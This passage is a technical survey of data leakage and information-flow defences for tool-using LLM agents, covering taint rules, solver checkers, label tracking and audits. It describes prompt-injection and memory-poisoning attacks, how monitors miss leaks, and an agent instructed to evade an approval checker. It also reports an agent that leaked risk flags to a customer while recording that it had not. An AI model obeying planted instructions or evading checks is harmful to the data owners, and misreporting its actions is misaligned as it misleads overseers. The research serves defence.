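PhantomPolicy hides the facts by design, but agents also leak data when the task or its written guidelines make clear what is sensitive. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The test covered 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding staff, processing refunds and writing public help pages, and involved no attacker. Each institute built its own test setup and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task. Another model graded the runs against a checklist, and people reviewed a tenth of them.

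Between 15% and 58% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the setup. The agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria, so a typical unsafe run failed only a few of them, but failing even one can be enough to leak confidential data.

One task crosses a boundary much like the pump maker's. The agent has to copy build settings from a private code repository to a public template and leave out the passwords, keys and server addresses. Two of the models met every correctness criterion, but no model handled the data fully safely in more than 10% of its runs. The agent had to read the private files and write to the public repository to do the task, so no permission could have blocked the unsafe runs without also blocking the safe ones.

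In a refund task, an agent noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It then listed the flags in a message to the customer and recorded that it had not revealed them. The exact percentages are less reliable than these examples, because the same model scored 58% on Singapore's tasks in one setup and 35% in the other.

*CI-Work* (2026), a benchmark by Wenjie Fu of Huazhong University of Science and Technology and colleagues, has 125 simulated workplace messaging tasks that mix information the recipient needs with related information the recipient should not get. Violation rates ran from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) describes an agent negotiating a software renewal that gave the vendor the current usage figures, as it should, but also the company's negotiating tactics, its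 reserve budget and a planned acquisition. LeadDev also reports that pointing the agent to the relevant documents nearly doubled the violation rate, so more precise instructions from the analyst may not help.

Agents in *CI-Work* generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues. This is mildly encouraging for a dual-zone network, although a model may not treat a search query as a message to an outsider.

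A company could have a second model read the whole run and judge it, but this helps only if the model applies the right rule. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,000 complete runs, about half of them unsafe. In some, an early step caused harm only several turns later. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe runs, but nearly a third of the runs it flagged were safe.

### What a monitor can enforce

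Some rules are beyond any monitor, however good its memory. Schneider worked out the limit in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls belong to this class. So do reference monitors, components outside the model that check every action before it happens and that the model cannot alter. Such a mechanism can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

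- Whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can put it right.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. They require that some definite bad thing never happens. Basin (2012) counts history-based access control among them, which would include the Chinese Wall. Schneider illustrates the idea with a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. A machine with two states can enforce it. Applied to the pump maker, this is the dual-zone version of the high-water mark:

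| State | Internal read | Web request |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing internal read yet | Allow, and move to the other state | Allow |
| Internal data read | Allow | Block |

One bit of memory is enough to stop the Eastmere search. The company can also keep its narrow permissions, because monitors that run together enforce all their rules.

Noninterference, the requirement that outsiders see the same thing whatever the internal data holds, fails Schneider's first condition. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, treat a system as the set *T* of all its possible runs. Noninterference then requires that

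for every run *t* in *T*, there is a run *t*′ in *T* with no internal inputs and the same events visible to outsiders.

A monitor watches the run *t*. It cannot check whether *t*′ exists, because *t*′ is a different run that may never take place. Clarkson and Schneider call conditions on whole sets of runs hyperproperties, and every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty.

One example is a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among these unpredictably. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that requires this. A second program always outputs the secret. Every run of the second program is also a possible run of the first, so a monitor that accepts all the runs of the first must also accept all the runs of the second, even though the second reveals the secret each time.

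The briefing agent's search for "municipal water budgets" can leak data in the same way. An agent that runs the search every quarter and one that runs it only after orders fall send the same query in a bad quarter. They can be told apart only by checking what each does in a good quarter. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) uses a counterfactual test to tell whether protected data influenced a tool call or the output merely varied as usual. In its synthetic benchmark, agents violated an explicit policy in 40 of 90 restricted sessions.

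Better engineering of the monitor doesn't remove this limit. *Local Allow, Global Deny* proves that a monitor that never flags a compliant run misses every violation in one class of violations involving pairs of runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods that compare runs, but they need more than the one run in progress. Program analysis can reason about all possible runs from a program's code, but a language model has no such code to analyse unless it commits to a full plan beforehand, as in Girrens and Wang's system. *PACE* (2026), a defence for agents, therefore uses noninterference as a standard for comparison and does not claim to achieve it.

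A monitor can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that blocks the forbidden flow and that it can check on a single run. According to Schneider, all run-time mechanisms for preventing information flow work this way. Under the two-state rule, for example, outsiders see only the requests the agent sent before its first internal query, so what they see does not depend on what the database holds.

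A stricter rule also forbids harmless runs. In the extreme case, a rule that permits no runs is perfectly secure. The two-state rule blocks a search for "submersible pump market" after the database query, even if the agent would have sent the same search in any quarter. It also blocks the briefing, which has to start from the sales figures.

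## How does a rule over the whole session close the way out?

Wu and colleagues base a fuller policy for a dual-zone network on the same idea as the two-state rule. The agent works in one zone at a time, and a checker must approve every action, including a switch between zones. The rules apply to the whole session, which consists of the run and the checker's security record of it.

### The state and the five rules

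The checker records three facts about the session:

- the zone *Z*, which is internal or outside
- the taint *T*, which is true if the session has read confidential data (a session without taint is "clean" below)
- the privilege *P*, a number that determines whether the session may change the rules

In the formulas, *Z* and *T* are the values before an action, *Z*′ and *T*′ are the values after it, and ⇒ means "requires".

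| Rule | What it requires | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Read rule | The agent reads confidential data only in the internal zone | confidential read ⇒ *Z* = internal |
| Taint rule | A confidential read taints the session | confidential read ⇒ *T*′ = true |
| Contact rule | The agent contacts nothing outside while it is in the internal zone | *Z* = internal ⇒ no outside contact |
| Exit rule | A tainted session does not enter the outside zone | *T* = true ⇒ *Z*′ ≠ outside |
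| Tamper rule | Only a session with the highest privilege changes the rules | rule change ⇒ *P* ≥ *P*max |

The formulas leave two gaps. Wu and colleagues describe the taint as irreversible, but their formula covers only the step when the agent reads the data. The formulas also allow a single action to read a record and move the session outside. The exit rule would miss such an action because it checks the taint's value from before the step. A complete version therefore needs two more conditions. Only a confidential read can change the taint, which then never clears, and a read must leave the zone unchanged.

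### Why a tainted session never gets outside

With those conditions added, zone and taint give four possible states.

| State | Confidential read | Outside contact | Switch to the other zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, clean | Allowed; becomes internal, tainted | Blocked (contact rule) | Allowed; becomes outside, clean |
| Internal, tainted | Allowed; no change | Blocked (contact rule) | Blocked (exit rule) |
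| Outside, clean | Blocked (read rule) | Allowed; no change | Allowed; becomes internal, clean |
| Outside, tainted | Blocked (read rule) | Blocked (exit rule) | Allowed; becomes internal, tainted |

No allowed action in the table leads to the bottom row, so "the session is never both outside and tainted" is an invariant, a condition that holds in every state a run can reach. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the condition holds at the start and that no single step can break it.

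1. The session starts clean, so the condition holds.
2. If the session is already tainted, the exit rule requires every allowed action to end in the internal zone.
3. If the session is clean and the action is not a confidential read, the session stays clean.
4. If the session is clean and the action is a confidential read, the read rule requires the internal zone. The read does not change the zone, so the session ends up internal and tainted.
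5. If the checker refuses the action, the state stays as it was.

The pump maker wants a slightly different guarantee, that the agent contacts nobody outside after it has read the sales database. This follows from the invariant. After the read, the session stays tainted permanently, so it stays in the internal zone, where the contact rule blocks every outside contact. The argument holds for a run of any length.

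Wu and colleagues prove a more general theorem that is less informative about leaks. They show that, whatever the rules are, a system stays within them if a checker blocks every action that would break them. This is nearly true by definition, so the protection depends on choosing the right rules.

### What fails without each rule

| Rule removed | What the pump maker's agent could then do |
|---|---|
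| Read rule | Query the sales database from the outside zone. The exit rule would refuse the next web request, but the records would already have crossed the boundary. |
| Taint rule | Query the database, switch to the outside zone with a clean record and search for Eastmere. |
| Contact rule | Query the database and search for Eastmere without leaving the internal zone. |
| Exit rule | Query the database, switch to the outside zone while tainted and search for Eastmere. |
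| Tamper rule | Query the database, delete the exit rule and leave. |

Without the contact rule, the data leaks even though the invariant still holds, because the invariant only requires that the session never enter the outside zone. A company that verified only the invariant would miss the leak.

The tamper rule fails if the agent can raise its own privilege, so the checker must treat a privilege increase as a rule change too.

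### How a solver checks an action before it runs

A constraint solver is a program that takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and works out whether any set of values satisfies them all. Wu and colleagues use a solver called Z3. Each action goes through these steps:

1. The model writes its next action in a fixed format, with a name and parameters. The system rejects anything else, including explanations and appeals.
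2. A translation program, which contains no language model, turns the action into a formula. It ignores any proof of safety that the model supplies.
3. The solver receives the current state, the action and the rules as one list of conditions.
4. If the conditions can all hold together, the system runs the action and updates the state. If they contradict each other, the system refuses the action, and the solver reports which conditions clashed.

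When an agent in a tainted session asks to go outside, the list includes *T* = true, *Z*′ = outside and the exit rule, *T* = true ⇒ *Z*′ ≠ outside. Together, *T* = true and the exit rule imply *Z*′ ≠ outside, which contradicts *Z*′ = outside.

The solver searches for any values that satisfy the rules, so the translation has to set every value the rules mention. If the translation didn't set *Z*′, the solver could choose *Z*′ = internal, find no contradiction and approve a switch to the outside zone. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by treating the action's parameters as constants.

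For four states, a lookup table would work as well as a solver. A solver is more useful when rules involve amounts, such as a daily payment limit. *Sapien* (2026) instead compiles a policy into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and permitted moves, and checks each call against the run so far. *LEANGUARD* (2026) evaluates calls against policies written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and returns feedback on a refused call so that the model can correct it.

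### Two small tests

Wu and colleagues tried the five rules on one long case. They gave the model Kimi k2.5 access to a simulated company network and told it to get around the approval process and send internal data out. The run lasted 12 rounds:

- In rounds 1 to 3, the checker refused outside contact from the internal zone, and the agent then switched zones as the rules allow.
- In rounds 4 to 6, the checker refused a confidential read from the outside zone. The agent went back inside and read the data, which tainted the session.
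- In rounds 7 to 12, the checker refused the switch to the outside zone and then every attempt to break the block. The agent gave up and called its position a "catch-22".

The case shows that the software applied the rules correctly along one path with one model, but it can't show how often a determined agent would find an action that the translation gets wrong.

The other test compared the solver with a stateless checker, which looks at each action alone, and with a language model acting as judge. It used a different policy, a daily payment limit of 500 yuan. In 30 cases the agent tried to exceed the limit by splitting a payment, and in 30 it tried to change the limit or its own privilege. Another 30 were ordinary payments. In one split case, the agent paid 350 yuan and then tried to pay 250. The solver refused the second payment because the total would have reached 600, whereas a stateless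 checker would check only the 250 yuan payment.

| Model proposing the actions | Attacks blocked by the stateless checker | By the judge model | By the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 50.0% | 43.3% | 100% |
| **Average time per decision** | 0.001 ms | 15.3 s | 0.44 ms |

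Wu and colleagues call these percentages accuracy, but they are consistent with the paper's other scores only if they are the percentage of the 60 attacks that were blocked. The only false alarms came from the judge, which blocked 2 of the 30 ordinary payments when GPT-5.4 proposed them. A sixth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced no valid runs.

The solver's perfect score is close to guaranteed, because every attack in the test aimed to break a rule that the solver already had. The stateless checker's 98.3% with Gemini 3 Flash must come from the actions that model proposed, since the checker did not change. The times are not directly comparable, because the solver's figure covers only the solving, while the judge's includes writing out its whole answer. Wu and colleagues present both tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as representative benchmarks. Neither test measures how often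 the dual-zone rules would block useful work.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is about the checker's record of the session. It applies to the real network only under three assumptions, which Wu and colleagues state.

**Faithful translation** requires each action to do what its formula says and nothing more. Suppose the pump maker's agent opens an internal sales dashboard, and the page loads a logo from an outside server. The checker records only an internal read, even though the agent's machine also contacted the outside server.

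The rule requires **complete mediation**, meaning that every action must pass through the checker. If the agent can run a script that opens its own network connection, the contact rule never applies to that connection.

**Complete rules.** The checker proves only that the agent followed the stated rules, and the agent can still do something unsafe that they don't cover. If nobody has marked the discount file as confidential, reading it leaves the session clean. The session also stays clean if an analyst types "Eastmere's orders fell 31%, find out why" into the task, because the agent has read nothing from the database. Data that the agent saves needs its own label, or a later session that opens it will still count as clean.

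*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the translation problem for coding agents, whose commands often do more than their text shows. Tether first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests at a proxy. It records the command's effects at the operating-system level and checks them against the policy. It then either applies the changes to the real file system and releases the requests, or discards everything.

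Tether's state includes a taint, a privilege level and labels on files and network addresses. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that seven invariants hold for runs of any length. One is that data marked secret never reaches a host outside the local network. Lean checks every step, so a proof that relied on an unstated condition, such as "a read leaves the zone unchanged", would fail.

Tether's evaluation used recorded runs from two collections of software tasks, with one shared set of rules and task-specific labels. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, blocked 89.2% of the attacks when given the same policy in writing. It stopped fewer harmless runs (3.5%), but it missed attacks hidden inside scripts and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

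This evidence is much stronger than the 12-round case, but it has limits. Sistla and colleagues refined the rules by trying them on benchmark runs, so false alarms may be more common on new tasks. The scope also leaves out background processes and database queries. Tether can detect a database connection and block it or ask a person, but it cannot yet track the data that comes back. This limit affects the briefing, which depends on a database.

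Sistla and colleagues also had a model attack Tether in a small test environment. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version and in none after two rounds of repairs. The repairs closed gaps in the translation, which was a weak point even though Tether was built to translate faithfully. For example, the early translation overlooked hard links, which are second names for the same file.

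### The briefing in either order

The five-rule policy is essentially a high-water mark with zones added, so whether the pump maker's agent can write its briefing depends on the order in which it works. If it does the web research first, the session goes as follows:

1. The agent starts in the outside zone with a clean session and collects news on water budgets, tariffs and competitors.
2. It switches to the internal zone. The news stays in its context.
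3. It queries the sales database, which taints the session.
4. It writes the briefing and saves it to an internal folder.

The checker allows every step, and the web requests reveal nothing about the database.

If the agent starts with the database, its first query taints the session, and it can no longer reach the internet, even for a harmless search. The agent can still write a briefing from the sales figures alone, but without the part that explains them.

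An agent that works web-first has to guess what it will need. With six product lines in eight countries, it might have to research all 48 combinations, when the figures would have shown that only two mattered. If it then finds an unexpected drop in a product it did not research, it can't go back to the web. The policy is therefore a poor fit for tasks like the briefing, where the data determines what to research.

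An agent that doesn't know the rules may also query the database first and discover too late that it can no longer reach the internet. *Sapien* adds the policy to the agent's context so the agent can plan around it. *Soteria* (2026) verifies a complete plan before anything runs, including that every possible run obeys the policy and that none can get stuck. A check like this would reject a database-first plan while the agent could still reorder the steps.

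The taint is also coarse, so looking up the price of one pump restricts the session as much as downloading the whole customer list. In Sistla and colleagues' test, 17 of the 74 false alarms came from reads of sensitive files, for example when a command searched every file on the machine and happened to open a secret one. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes session-level taint as sound but unusable for interactive agents, because a single excerpt from the web can make most of a session's stored memory inaccessible.

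### Web text can still steer the agent inside

The web-first order is also risky, because a trade-news page with hidden instructions can enter the agent's context in step 1 and still be there when the agent reaches the internal systems. The checker classifies the session as clean at that point because the taint records only confidential reads.

The attacker can't get the sales data out, because the exit and contact rules still apply. But none of the five rules stops the hidden instructions from influencing what the agent does inside the internal network. The briefing agent has few internal tools, so the likely damage is a false claim in the briefing. An agent that could also edit the price list or approve invoices could do serious harm without sending anything outside.

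Like the system that Girrens and Wang built, the five-rule policy would need an integrity rule as well. This could take the form of a second taint, *U*, for untrusted text:

- outside contact ⇒ *U*′ = true, and *U* never clears
- *U* = true ⇒ no consequential internal action, such as changing a price

The web-first briefing still works with this addition. The agent may read the database and save its draft but may not touch the price list. Sistla and colleagues proved invariants of this kind for their policy: once a coding agent has seen untrusted data, it cannot gain higher privileges or edit protected files other than caches.

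A rule can also close the way out once untrusted text enters the session. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule on a simulated email assistant with long-term memory. In the attack, a malicious email plants an instruction in the assistant's memory. When the user later mentions a sensitive matter such as tax, the assistant emails the details to the attacker. Under the rule, reading the inbox taints the session, anything the assistant then stores is also tainted, and retrieving a tainted memory taints the session that retrieves it. The rule blocks a tainted session from sending email.

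Without a defence, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of memory. The rule reduced this to zero. It also lowered average success on harmless tasks from 99% to 71% with one common type of memory. Tasks that didn't require sending an email were largely unaffected, but the assistant could no longer read the inbox and then send a reply without a person stepping in.

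### The same kind of rule as an instruction to the model

A company could tell the model the rules instead of using the checker. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy over a whole conversation works when the model has to apply it. In one scenario, an agent has access to a man's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife tries to obtain it.

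The agent's instructions came from an earlier project that used automated search to find strong attacks and defences. They require the model to act as a strict state machine. When someone asks for personal information, it must check the sender's identity, ask the person concerned for consent and wait for a genuine reply. Against the earlier project's attacks, the agent leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items.

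Shim and colleagues then tried three new attacks, none of which used prompt injection:

| Attack | Items leaked |
|---|---|
| Ask the agent to contribute its notes to a shared document | 52.2% |
| Ask it to delete the wrong entries from a list, so that the remaining ones reveal the truth | 75.6% |
| Send the request by email and have the agent put the details on a separate shared page | 43.8% |

The state machine starts its checks only when the model recognises a request for information. The shared document looked like ordinary teamwork, so the model never began them. Another round of automated search for better instructions barely helped, and the new attacks still leaked 39.7% to 69.7% of the items. Wu and colleagues' policy takes effect when the agent reads confidential data, and the checker records that read however the agent interprets the task.

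Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, moves enforcement into code that intercepts every tool call. It takes its labels from records of who owns each piece of data. With FlowSeal, the agent leaked at most 3.3% of the items across eight kinds of attack, including the three new ones. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% under the state-machine instructions. When Shim and colleagues switched off the interceptor but kept the instructions, leaks from the shared-document attack rose from 0.5% to 28.4%. Most runs used the model DeepSeek-V3.2, but two other models gave similar results on that attack.

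FlowSeal still relies on a language model for one decision. When the agent wants to write to an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the text with the protected records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". The confidentiality proof therefore holds only if that model makes no mistakes. FlowSeal also prevents some sharing that the owner would approve. In a test where owners agreed whenever asked, the agent passed on only 32.7% of the requested items under FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defences tested.

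Shim and colleagues also replaced the content check with a refusal for every unknown recipient, which is close to what the exit rule does to a tainted session. Leaks stayed low, at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. The setup exaggerates the loss of usefulness, because every recipient was unknown and the data owners ignored all requests for permission. The exit rule would likewise block the pump maker's agent from searching the web whenever it had looked at the sales figures first.

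## How is internal data tracked as the agent rewrites, stores and passes it on?

The exit rule depends only on whether a session has read confidential data. If the agent may write to some colleagues but not others, or if it resumes earlier work in a new session, the checker must also track which data went into each message, file or query.

In an ordinary program, the code shows which inputs each output depends on. If a payroll program computes *total* = *salary* + *bonus*, an analysis tool can read that line and give *total* the join of the labels on *salary* and *bonus*. A language model instead computes each word of its output from all the text in its context, so any output may depend on any input, even when the two share no wording. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats tracking labels through a model as an open problem and assumes that, for now, an output must carry the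 combined labels of all its inputs.

### The cautious rule

Costa and colleagues built this assumption into a basic agent loop that tracks labels. Their full system, FIDES, adds a way to keep a result out of the context when it would raise the context's label. The basic loop handles each step of a run as follows:

1. A tool returns a result with a label attached. If the result has several fields, such as the sender and body of an email, each field can have its own label.
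2. The software adds the result to the context and raises the context's label to the join of the old label and the result's.
3. The model proposes a tool call. The call and each of its arguments inherit the context's label.
4. A policy engine compares these labels with the policy for that tool. If the call fails the check, the software does not make it.
5. If the call goes ahead, its result gets the join of the call's label and the labels of everything the tool read.

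With ℓ for "label of" and ⊕ for the join, the rules are

ℓ(new context) = ℓ(old context) ⊕ ℓ(result)

ℓ(call) = ℓ(context)

ℓ(result) = ℓ(call) ⊕ ℓ(arguments) ⊕ ℓ(data the tool read).

The model takes no part in the labelling, so a malicious web page cannot change a label by manipulating the model. Under the last rule, if the pump maker's agent could fetch a news page after querying the sales database, the page would come back labelled internal, although anyone can read it online, because the agent's choice of that page may reflect what it saw in the database.

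Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for the check in step 4:

- The trust policy allows a consequential call only if the call and all its arguments have a trusted label.
- The reader policy allows a call to send information through a channel only if everyone the channel reaches may read that information. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* is the set of people the channel reaches, the condition is *R* ⊆ *S*.

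### The briefing under both policies

Suppose the agent runs on the basic loop, and the analyst and the 12 regional managers may read any data it retrieves from the sales database. Data in a web search can reach anyone, so *R* is everybody, while data saved to the managers' folder reaches only those 13 people.

| Order of work | Proposed call | Context label at that point | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
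| Database first | Query the sales database | Trusted, everybody | Allowed |
| | Search for "Eastmere Water pump orders down 31% reason" | Trusted, 13 readers | Refused by the reader policy |
| | Search for "submersible pump market" | Trusted, 13 readers | Refused by the reader policy |
| | Save the draft to the managers' folder | Trusted, 13 readers | Allowed |
| Web first | Search for trade news | Trusted, everybody | Allowed |
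| | Query the sales database | Untrusted, everybody | Allowed, if the company does not class reading as consequential |
| | Save the draft to the managers' folder | Untrusted, 13 readers | Allowed, if the company does not class saving as consequential |
| | Change a price in the price list | Untrusted, 13 readers | Refused by the trust policy |

The labels give the same result for web access as the five-rule policy. They also add a check on recipients inside the company and limit what web text can trigger there.

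The pump maker needs both policies. With the trust policy alone, the agent could query the database and then search for Eastmere, because everything it had read would be trusted. The reader policy alone would leave the price list open to hidden instructions, as the five-rule policy does.

FIDES labels the user's message trusted and public by default. If an analyst types an unpublished figure into the task, FIDES therefore treats that figure as public. The company could label every analyst's message internal, but the reader policy would then block the first web search of every run.

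### Labelling only what the model used

The cautious rule gives an output the label of a document even if the model ignored the document. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in programs that call language models. In calls from 2,103 families of open-source repositories, between 12% and 14% of the pieces of data inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output, so the cautious label was correct for most inputs to a single call. In an agent, though, one unnecessary label stays in the context and restricts every later step.

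Costa and colleagues describe a more permissive method by Siddiqui and colleagues. The software estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model write the response again with only those messages in view. The new response gets only those messages' labels. If the pump maker's agent proposed a search for "submersible pump market", the software could remove the database result and have the model write the search again. The new search would count as public because the model wrote it without seeing the sales figures.

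Other methods examine the model's internals. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much small changes to an input would alter the output. In one of its examples, an address in the prompt contributes nothing to the answer. GIF gives the address a score of zero, while a simpler measure assigns it 9% of the influence.

Xu and colleagues point out that such sensitivity measures fail when the model is certain of its answer. Suppose the agent reads the sales table and must name the product line whose sales fell the most. If one line fell much further than the rest, small changes to the figures don't change the answer, so the measured influence is close to zero even though the answer comes entirely from the table. Confident answers are common. For one in five outputs of the model Qwen3-8B, all the alternatives together had a probability below 1%. Another test, which removes an input to see whether the output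 changes, fails when the same fact appears twice in the context.

Sightline, built by Xu and colleagues, instead uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one. They proved that in a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention. But the weights are rarely zero, and text the model doesn't use can still have a high weight. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. It then uses further examples to set a cut-off that misses no more than a chosen share of real dependencies.

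With that share set at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of real dependencies and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary ones, depending on the model. It took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. In a test on an agent with information-flow control, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past a policy against untrusted influence.

A 1% miss rate is harder to accept for data that must never leave, because one missing label on an outgoing query can release a customer's name, while an unnecessary label hinders the agent's work somewhat. If an agent proposed 20 web searches that drew on the sales figures, and misses were independent, the chance of at least one going out without its label would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In practice, calls built from the same template tend to be missed together. The 1% is also an average that holds only while new calls resemble those in the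 calibration set, and an attacker can write inputs that make them differ.

### Auditing the run afterwards

A company can also use evidence of influence to review finished runs, where a mistaken judgement does not itself release anything. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, present an auditor called NeuroTaint. It works from the log of a run and a list of sources and sinks. A source is a tool whose results an attacker may have written, and a sink is a tool that can do damage, such as one that sends email. NeuroTaint looks for three kinds of connection between them:

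- **Reworded content.** A web page tells a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo but to rewrite it in polished language. No phrase of the original survives.
- **A changed decision.** A poisoned search result tells the agent to submit its findings to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent calls a different tool from the one it would have used, and the text it sends contains nothing from the search result.
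- **Reuse in a later session.** An agent stores a revenue forecast in its memory on one day and puts it into a report three days later.

For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint first compares the outgoing text with earlier sources, looking for a marker it planted in the source, shared strings and similar meaning, both across whole documents and passage by passage. If nothing matches, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained neutral text. It saves its record of where data came from along with the data, so that tracking can continue in later sessions.

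Cai and colleagues found no existing benchmark for this task, so they created TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, material from the source is meant to reach or influence the sink. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and used the majority verdict.

| | Real flows found (of 200) | Real flows missed | False alarms (of 200) | F1 score |
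|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 13 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 92 | 106 | 0.522 |

The F1 score combines the share of real flows found with the share of alarms that were correct. The 106 false alarms show the drawback of a cautious rule, which is based on what the agent has read and so cannot detect whether a report actually used a web page.

The 92 misses are weaker evidence against FIDES. Cai and colleagues tested a version that looks for known paths from a source tool to a sink tool. The rule that Costa and colleagues define instead gives every call the label of the whole context, so it should cover a changed decision within one session. The tested version also raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of the misses and may reflect the setup more than the method. The reuse of stored data is a real gap, because the tested version's labels ended with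 the session.

Most of NeuroTaint's misses came after repeated paraphrasing, as happens to sales figures when an agent repeatedly redrafts a briefing. Its false alarms were mainly outputs that covered the same topic as a source or that the model could have written from general knowledge.

The audit takes a quarter of a second per step on average, but it runs after the data has left. The pump maker could use it to find out that Monday's search contained a sales figure, and which tool's label or policy failed to stop it.

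### How a new session can launder data

Rules that apply to a whole session protect data only during that session. For example, if the pump maker's agent keeps a notes file between tasks and the file tool returns text without labels, those rules would not protect internal data read from the file in a later session.

1. On Monday, the agent queries the sales database. Its context becomes internal, so it can no longer search the web.
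2. It writes "Eastmere down 31%, find out why" in the notes file and finishes.
3. On Tuesday, the analyst asks it to continue. The new session starts with a public context.
4. The agent reads the note, which arrives without a label, and searches the web for Eastmere.

Both sessions pass the checker. Nobody attacked the agent, and it did nothing unusual, since many agents handle long tasks by leaving notes for the next session. A memory store or a message to another agent would have the same effect as the file.

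As with the email assistant's memory, the remedy is to store the label with the data and restore it when an agent reads the data again. The stored labels also need protection, because an agent that can edit them can relabel an internal note as public. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing what agents do and finds that few report protecting their records against tampering. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the full chain from a source through tools and memory to a final action.

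SPA, a system by Girrens and Wang that plans every step in advance, saves each result of a query with its label and a short description. When the user makes a new request, the planning model is given only the descriptions of these results. If the plan needs a stored value, the software fetches it during execution and restores its original label. The planning model writes the descriptions before any tool runs, so they cannot contain anything a tool returns, such as an attacker's text or a sales figure.

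In an example from Girrens and Wang, a user asks the agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The hidden instruction never reaches the planning model. The account number comes back still labelled untrusted, so a payment tool that requires trusted input rejects it. The tool would also reject the account number on a genuine invoice from outside, unless somebody had endorsed it.

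To measure this, Girrens and Wang adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, chat, travel and banking tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. They split each of its 97 tasks into two to five requests, so that later requests depend on earlier results. They also ran 949 attacks against each configuration.

| Test and configuration | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
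|---|---|---|
| Single request, label checks off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request, label checks on | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, label checks off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, label checks on | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Several requests, checks off, stored values visible to the planner | 65.9% | 0.6% |

With the checks on, later requests retrieved the stored result they needed in 89.9% of cases where an earlier request had saved one, so the mechanism for storing and retrieving labeled data works. The drop in completed tasks comes mostly from the integrity rule, since many ordinary tasks act on outside data. SPA rejected about 45% of plans in the multi-request test.

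The labels' security benefit is less clear from these figures. Attacks almost never succeeded even with the checks off, because planning in advance stopped most of them. Two of the successful attacks recorded with the checks on were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used seldom tests delayed effects, so the benchmark provides little evidence about attackers who target the stored data itself.

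### Passing data to another agent

Many systems split work between a coordinating agent and others that each have a few tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it is secure. They worked with CaMeL, a design with two models. A planning model turns the user's request into a program and never sees what the tools return. A separate model without tools reads the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

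Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants, and hid in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

1. The database agent returned the records. Its planning model did not see them.
2. The coordinator had the records summarised. Its planning model did not see them either.
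3. The coordinator's program inserted the summary into a message: send this to Julie.
4. The notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its planning model read the hidden instruction and added an email to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The text was untrusted in the coordinator but became trusted when it reached the next agent, because each agent treats the agent that calls it as its user. They also prove that in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data into another agent's instructions. The proof assumes that the agents can pass the result of one tool to another tool, as most useful agents can.

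Multi-CaMeL splits each message between agents into two parts. The first holds the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The second holds data as named variables, which keep their labels and can't be read by the receiving planning model. To have a summary sent, for example, the coordinator would write "send the provided content to the recipient" as the instruction and attach the summary as data.

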